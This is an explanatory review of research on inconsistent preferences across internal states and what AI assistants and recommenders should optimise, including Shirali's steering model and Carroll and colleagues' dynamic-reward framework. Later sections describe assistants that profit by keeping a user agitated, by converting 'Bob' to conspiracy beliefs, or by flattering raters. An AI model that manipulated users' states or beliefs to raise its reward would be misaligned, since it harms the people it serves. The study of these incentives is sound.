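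Li and Zhao also don't record whether a shopper is excited or bored when she buys, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a single coefficient. Data on whether buyers later played the second game would give a better estimate of n, much as returned coats revealed some of the regret in catalogue orders.

A platform that knows a shopper's bias can use it to sell to her rather than to protect her. Li and Zhao suggest that sellers could aim bundle promotions at the shoppers whose bias makes them most likely to buy.

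### The burden of steering

Users can also try to teach the algorithm by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. In the model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm optimises for total engagement.

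One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but gets drawn into songs by a favourite singer. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. Even if she always accepts calm music, the algorithm gets more engagement by recommending the singer unless she refuses those songs more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up a song she would enjoy. Many other listeners want the singer, and their behaviour shapes what the algorithm recommends by default, which makes it harder for her to steer it towards calm music.

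A simplified calculation shows why foresight matters. Suppose that each song by the singer is worth 1 to her, each piece of calm music is worth 2, her discount factor is β, and the algorithm switches permanently after three refusals. Giving up three songs is worthwhile only if β³ is greater than 0.5, so β must be above 0.79. Shirali proves that the full model has similar thresholds. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective.

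Shirali also shows that a signal that slightly lowers the user's payoff can greatly reduce this burden. In the simplified case, suppose she could keep listening and press a button that lowers her payoff by only 0.1 each time. If three presses had the same effect as three refusals, she would need a β of only 0.45. This works only if the platform treats a press as a sign of what she wants, even when she goes on listening.

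These results come from a model, not from data on real users. The model assumes that the reflective system always controls the decision to engage, but someone too tired to refuse the first song can't use the strategy. The model does allow the same person to want different things in different sessions. After work, she may be happy to hear the singer for hours, so what the algorithm learned in the afternoon could be wrong by evening.

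Choosing an algorithm once would be less work than correcting it repeatedly. In an experiment by Schleef (2026), people made better choices with an algorithm that served only their interests than with a biased one. They were willing to pay for the better recommendations, but the amounts varied widely. The platform had introduced the bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would pay for protection from their own impulses.

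### Inferring motives from interaction logs

AI assistants with access to a person's files and screen can observe much more than clicks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that the inversion problem leads current assistants to repeat what users do without addressing why they do it. For example, a student who often asks a chatbot to do her homework may want to learn the subject but have too many commitments.

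The method first uses a language model to turn logs into short factual observations. A reasoning model then groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and suggests a motive for each group. It repeats the process on the motives it has found, so later conclusions draw on evidence from more applications and days. One observation can belong to several groups. For example, the model may infer that a person takes on too much if it groups a day she spent on minor administrative tasks with her volunteering for extra duties, or that she is procrastinating if it groups that day with her unfinished priorities.

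In 174 ratings, the inferred motives scored 1.17 for depth on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for an existing method. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added depth did not sacrifice accuracy, although the average accuracy rating was lower, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. They also built an assistant that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and proposed tasks it could do for them. Participants judged that proposals using the inferred motives met their underlying needs better and were no less useful immediately.

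Behaviour alone can't supply all the assumptions the method needs, so it relies on what the language model has learned about why people act as they do. The method's accuracy is hard to check because people may accept any flattering or plausible account of themselves, just as Wu's participants usually accepted a switched answer as their own choice. Four days is also a short time to separate a lasting motive from a passing state. A person with a deadline on Friday may look anxious and overcommitted all week, and the assistant would need records from calmer weeks to learn that she usually isn't.

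## Deciding which states should count

An assistant could correctly infer what its user wants in each internal state, how strongly she wants it and how often each state occurs, and still not have enough to act on. What she wants in one state can conflict with what she wants in another.

She needs one setting for her outgoing email. Setting A holds every message overnight so that she can reconsider it, and setting B sends every message at once. She is calm 80% of the time and then prefers A by 1 point. She is agitated the other 20% of the time and then prefers B by 6 points. At least five rules could turn these facts into a decision:

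| Rule | Setting it selects |
|---|---|
| **Trust her calm state** | A |
| **Trust the state in which she lives with the outcome** | A if she is calm then, B if she is agitated |
| **Average over her states, weighted by time** | B, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 |
| **Accept only rankings that no state reverses** | Neither |
| **Ask her which states to trust** | Depends on her answer, and perhaps on when she gives it |

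### Calm, lived and average preferences

The argument for the calm state is that a calm person can weigh the relief of sending an angry message against the trouble it will cause. Philosophers have proposed stricter versions of this rule. Carroll and colleagues cite Richard Brandt, who in 1959 described an ideal judge as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth, who even required omniscience. A calm user meets only one of these conditions. She may have little idea, for instance, of how bad it feels to be agitated and unable to reply.

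Read and van Leeuwen's standard gives priority to a person's preferences in the state in which she experiences the outcome. This works best when she experiences the whole outcome in one state, as when she eats a snack. If she sends an angry email, however, she feels relief while she is agitated and gets a reply the next morning, when she may be calm. The assistant then needs another rule for combining her evaluations from the two states.

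An average counts every part of her life and gives more weight to stronger preferences. If an outcome will arrive at a random moment, the average is also the best estimate of how she will value it then. But it requires measuring her preferences in both states on a common scale. If agitation makes everything seem urgent, a point might mean half as much when she is agitated. Her preference for B would then shrink to 3 calm points, the average would become 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and A would win. Her choices alone can't show whether to make this correction, though pricing the options in money to be paid far in the future might.

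Asking her how happy she is may not avoid the problem. Bernheim, a welfare economist, argues that direct measures of well-being raise serious conceptual difficulties of their own. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds that people's judgments of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

The conflict would disappear if the assistant could use A when she is calm and B when she is agitated. On average, this would be 0.8 points better for her than always using B and 1.2 points better than always using A. Matching the outcome to the state is usually sensible for food, but less clearly so for email, because the calm user may want the delay specifically for when she is agitated.

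### Rankings that no state reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on choices that do not conflict. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. They show that under weak assumptions these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can distinguish more options without overruling some of her choices.

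This rule leaves A and B unranked, but it can still reject a setting C that loses one message in ten if she would turn C down in both states. However, a single mistaken choice can remove a ranking. Taken literally, the rule would rank nothing for someone who follows the softmax choice rule, because such a person picks each option some of the time.

The analyst must also decide what counts as an option. Bernheim and Rangel separate options from ancillary conditions, which are features of a choice, such as the way a menu presents its dishes, that may affect what people pick but should not affect how a planner evaluates the result. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. The colour of a car would stay the same, but the moment when the person decided would not.

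Hunger can be part of the outcome or an ancillary condition, depending on when it occurs. Bernheim and Rangel treat it as part of the outcome, so an option is a plan, such as "a burger if hungry, a salad if full", and someone who wants different food in different states is not being inconsistent. That makes sense for hunger at the time of eating. In the Amsterdam experiment, however, people's hunger at the time of ordering also affected their choices. Someone who was full could have ordered for them, so by the same test this hunger is an ancillary condition, and orders placed while hungry and while full give conflicting guidance about the same snack.

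Bernheim and Rangel also discuss a person who picks y in advance but x when the moment arrives. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is further from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot determine which choice to trust. They prefer to keep both and accept the ambiguity.

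Their framework does allow an analyst to discard some choices. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to take in information or to do what she intended. If the analyst discards the email user's agitated choices on these grounds, the rule selects A. But a calm person may be unable to take in what agitation is like, and if the analyst discards her calm choices for that reason, the rule selects B. Either way, the analyst makes a value judgement in deciding which choices to discard.

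### Errors in planning and errors in acting

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a user with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Economists have two standard explanations for such reversals. Krügel and Uhl point out in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* (2023) that these explanations have opposite implications.

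If the cause is present bias, she makes the error when she acts. Her plan expresses what she really wants, so the assistant should refuse to place the order. If the cause is projection bias, she made the error while planning, because she underestimated how much she would want the food. Her later request expresses what she really wants, so the assistant should place the order. Krügel and Uhl object that an adviser who is free to choose the diagnosis can justify almost any intervention by calling whichever preference the adviser dislikes biased.

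Experiments can partly separate the two diagnoses. Present bias does not explain why people's hunger when ordering changed what they wanted delivered a week later. But Krügel and Uhl offer another explanation, in which an employee who has just eaten may know how much she will want chocolate next week and order fruit anyway because she disapproves of that desire. They call this a sympathy gap, as opposed to an empathy gap, in which she fails to foresee the desire. Similarly, someone might order a handmade surfboard in summer, for use the following year, knowing that her priorities will change and that in winter she would rather spend the money on a snowboard.

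A 2008 experiment by Sayette and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether people have mispredicted a later preference or disapprove of it. Smokers stated the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking for another five minutes at a later session, after at least 12 hours without nicotine. Those who had been smoking normally asked for less than those who were already craving a cigarette, and revised their answers more at the later session. Sayette and colleagues concluded that the smokers who had not been craving a cigarette had underestimated how much they would value smoking. But this group had predicted the strength of their later urge about as well as the other group had, so Krügel and Uhl suggest that these smokers may have understood the urge and disapproved of it.

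The accurate predictions are weaker evidence of disapproval than they seem, because under the projection bias formula a smoker could correctly predict a very strong urge and still underestimate how much she would pay to relieve it.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment gives better evidence of misprediction. People's guesses about others were biased towards their own condition even though errors cost them money, so disapproval can't explain the result. Evidence for disapproval comes from Krügel and Uhl's experiment on getting up early, in which rested and unrested people disagreed about the value of morning sleep in a way that the passage of time alone could not explain. Both misprediction and disapproval probably occur.

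Krügel and Uhl also doubt that people could keep making the same forecasting error without noticing. Someone who buys a coat in every cold snap and returns it in every mild spell should eventually learn from the earlier returns. Zhang's participants did learn quickly to allow for their tiredness. The Amsterdam employees had far more practice with hunger, so either people learn less from experience than Krügel and Uhl suppose, or some of those employees deliberately chose against what they expected to want later.

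An assistant should respond differently in the two cases. If its user wrongly predicted her own tastes, it can remind her how she felt last time and let her choose again. If she disagrees with her later self, she has no false belief to correct, and Krügel and Uhl recommend leaving her to manage the conflict. That is good advice for a government considering a tax on fast food, but it is less useful to an assistant that has already received conflicting instructions from her earlier and later selves, because the assistant can't obey one without overruling the other.

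### Mistakes people make when calm

People can make forecasting errors even when they plan calmly, as the patients taking buprenorphine did when they undervalued future doses. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, cite earlier research of this kind and suggest that sixteen-year-olds who are not addicted to tobacco may start smoking because they underestimate how strongly addiction will affect them. In that case, they make the harmful decision before they have felt any craving.

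Pain raises the same problem. A patient who feels well might refuse strong painkillers in advance, then beg for them when the pain arrives. Under the calm-state rule, her nurse should withhold them. A defender of the rule could reply that the calm person must also be well informed, and that this patient was not. But if being informed qualifies someone to decide, the patient in pain has a strong claim, since she knows more about the pain. She may know less about the drug's risks, or be less able to think about them, so she doesn't judge everything better in one state than in the other.

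### Finding mistakes with explicit assumptions

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) argues that economists can often identify both mistakes and preferences from behaviour if they state their assumptions openly. Economists start with a weak assumption about preferences, such as that people prefer more money to less. They can then infer people's beliefs from their bets and compare those beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, they look for a general theory of the mistake and use it to work out what people want.

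In one of their examples, a woman who has seen six heads in a row accepts a lower chance of winning to bet on tails. After six tails, she does the same to bet on heads. She evidently believes that a run of one result makes the other more likely. The researchers then let her choose which result wins her blueberries and which wins her huckleberries. After six heads, she wants the blueberries on tails, and after six tails, she wants them on heads. Given her mistaken belief, this shows that she prefers blueberries, because she attaches them to the result she thinks more likely. An economist who assumed she makes no mistakes could learn nothing from these choices about which berries she prefers.

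They apply the same method to projection bias. Suppose a diner earns a small payment for correctly predicting whether she will later order an appetizer or a full entrée. She bets on the entrée if she is hungry now and on the appetizer if she is full now, but her order depends only on how hungry she is when she makes it. She therefore mispredicts her own behaviour when her hunger changes. Such bets could help test Krügel and Uhl's alternative, because someone who foresees her later choice and disapproves of it should still bet on it. The payment must be too small to change what she orders.

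Kőszegi and Rabin argue, in reply to the worry that these assumptions let economists impose their own values, that the traditional approach also needs assumptions that no choice can confirm. That approach takes choices as proof of what is best for a person. Their extreme example is a person who would be happiest if somebody imposed a painful death on her, but only if she had no alternative. She would avoid death whenever she had a choice, so her behaviour would look normal, and we could rule out this preference only by common sense. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) argues more generally that even unlimited choices by perfectly rational people cannot reveal which situations make them better off without further assumptions or other kinds of data.

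The method is more useful for correcting false beliefs than for settling conflicts between states. The email user may correctly predict that she will want B when she is agitated, and win every bet about it. To recommend a setting, an analyst would also have to assume something about when she does not make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin expect many theories to include such assumptions, but here the assumption would determine which setting the analyst recommends.

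### Whether a consistent person exists underneath

Infante and colleagues doubt that a consistent preference always exists. They criticise what they call preference purification, in which analysts treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error. In their view, this implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Economists who rely on this picture have not explained how the inner agent thinks, or why its preferences would be consistent.

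"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a man called Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. In that case, correcting all of Joe's errors would not make his choices consistent.

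Internal states make the objection stronger, because SuperReasoner would presumably still get hungry and agitated. He would forecast these states correctly, but his forecasts would not determine how much weight his agitated wishes deserve. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about the Amsterdam experiment. The time of day when someone orders seems a bad reason to want a different snack next week, but that does not show whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar is the mistake.

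They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. A customer makes one when she pays a supplier more for exactly the same energy that another sells for less, because price is a standard that does not depend on her perceptions. Forecasting errors are similar in that researchers can compare a prediction with what happens. The objection therefore does little damage to the evidence that people mispredict their behaviour, but much more to the claim that one of two conflicting states reveals what a person really wants.

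Defenders of purification have replied that it does not need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that purification can rest on the second. An analyst could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that a hidden reasoner already has one. This avoids the implausible psychology, but coherence alone may not identify a single set, since the email user could become consistent by always wanting A or always wanting B.

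The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preferences was one of the main targets of the criticism, also responded. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the differences between approaches back to two principles. One is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that a person's own choices should determine what counts as good for her. The other is that what counts as good for her should not change with the context. When her choices do change with the context, an analyst can't fully satisfy both principles.

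### Letting the person decide

An analyst could instead ask the person which of her choices to trust. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried something similar in a laboratory. They gave participants an incentive to report which general principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and had a chance to reconsider any choices that conflicted with those principles. Many wanted to follow the principles and revised their choices accordingly.

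People might also endorse principles about internal states. An employee could agree that her hunger while ordering should not affect what she receives next week. She would then have identified a mistake by her own standards, which partly addresses the worry that economists are imposing theirs. But she would still have to decide whether to change the order she placed when hungry or the one she placed when full.

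The email user's answer could also depend on how she feels when she gives it. She may approve of the calm-state rule when calm and reject it when agitated. Recent experience of the other state may not prevent this, since the students in Ariely and Loewenstein's study returned to their original answers once their arousal had passed.

One precaution is to ask her in both states and adopt only a rule she accepts in both. Even if she can't settle on A or B, she might agree in both states to a procedure, such as waiting an hour before any change of setting takes effect. If there is no rule she accepts in both states, whoever decides when to ask her will in effect decide the outcome.

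### When the assistant can change her state

The calculation for the email user treated the time she spends in each state as fixed, but an assistant that deals with her every day may be able to change how often she is agitated. Suppose she gives it 1 point each time it does what she wants when she is calm, and 6 points each time it does what she wants when she is agitated. If it adapts to her state, it earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 points. If it also keeps her agitated half the time, it earns 3.5. Training it to maximise her ratings therefore rewards it for upsetting her. The assistant could also manipulate the rule that averages over time, because that rule selects B whenever she is agitated more than one-seventh of the time.

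Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which each cognitive state θ has its own reward function and the assistant's actions affect both the next environment state and the next θ. They use the term "cognitive states" instead of "preferences" because current reward-learning methods also pick up passing wants, mistaken beliefs and biases, and can't reliably separate them from preferences. They do not think that every difference between these reward functions reflects a real change in values. For example, if someone has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another, it is debatable whether her reward function has changed.

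Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer who includes θ in the environment state and learns a single reward that depends on both either leaves open which states should count or decides it without an argument. If the reward at each moment comes from the person's cognitive state at that moment, the engineer has adopted the lived-state rule. That reward leaves out people's wishes about what happens to them in other states, such as the calm email user's wish for a delay when she is agitated.

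Their main example shows that the lived-state rule can favour changing a person's preferences. An assistant can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. At first, he gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives them −100 and 100 respectively. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 100 points, whereas showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An assistant that maximises the total will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though he strongly objects at the start.

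A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it can create other problems. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention immediately and erodes trust later, so a short-sighted system may favour it when a far-sighted one would not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the assistant should aim for, and find a weakness in each:

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
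| **Real-time reward** | The person's at each moment | Rewards moving her into states that give high ratings |
| **Final reward** | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| **Initial reward** | The person's at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
| **Natural shifts** | The person's as she would have changed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
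| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person's at each moment, if the system does not alter how she changes | May permit little except inaction |
| **Myopic reward** | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do and still allows some influence |
| **Privileged reward** | The person's in one chosen state | Somebody has to choose the state |
| **Unambiguous desirability** | The person's in every state she could reach | May permit nothing except inaction |

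Existing systems resemble several of these. Carroll and colleagues compare the first row to recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time. Chatbot training partly resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them may score well.

Relying on the person's initial wishes can also harm her later self. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial wishes encourages him. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because his original self would have wanted it to.

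The calm-state rule is a version of privileged reward, but the ratings alone can't identify which state to privilege. Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her assistant can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she favours them, even for times when she is tired. Her ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

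These cases are invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. But better data on real people would not remove the difficulty, because in the examples the assistant already knows every reward function perfectly.

Unambiguous desirability, which is close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, allows an action only if the result is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. This protects Bob, but it stops the assistant from nudging Diana. In the email example, the outcome depends on the existing setting. If the user's email program already holds messages overnight, she would object to B when calm, so A stays. If it already sends them at once, she would object to A when agitated, so B stays. When no action passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers may need to ask whether they should build the system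 at all.
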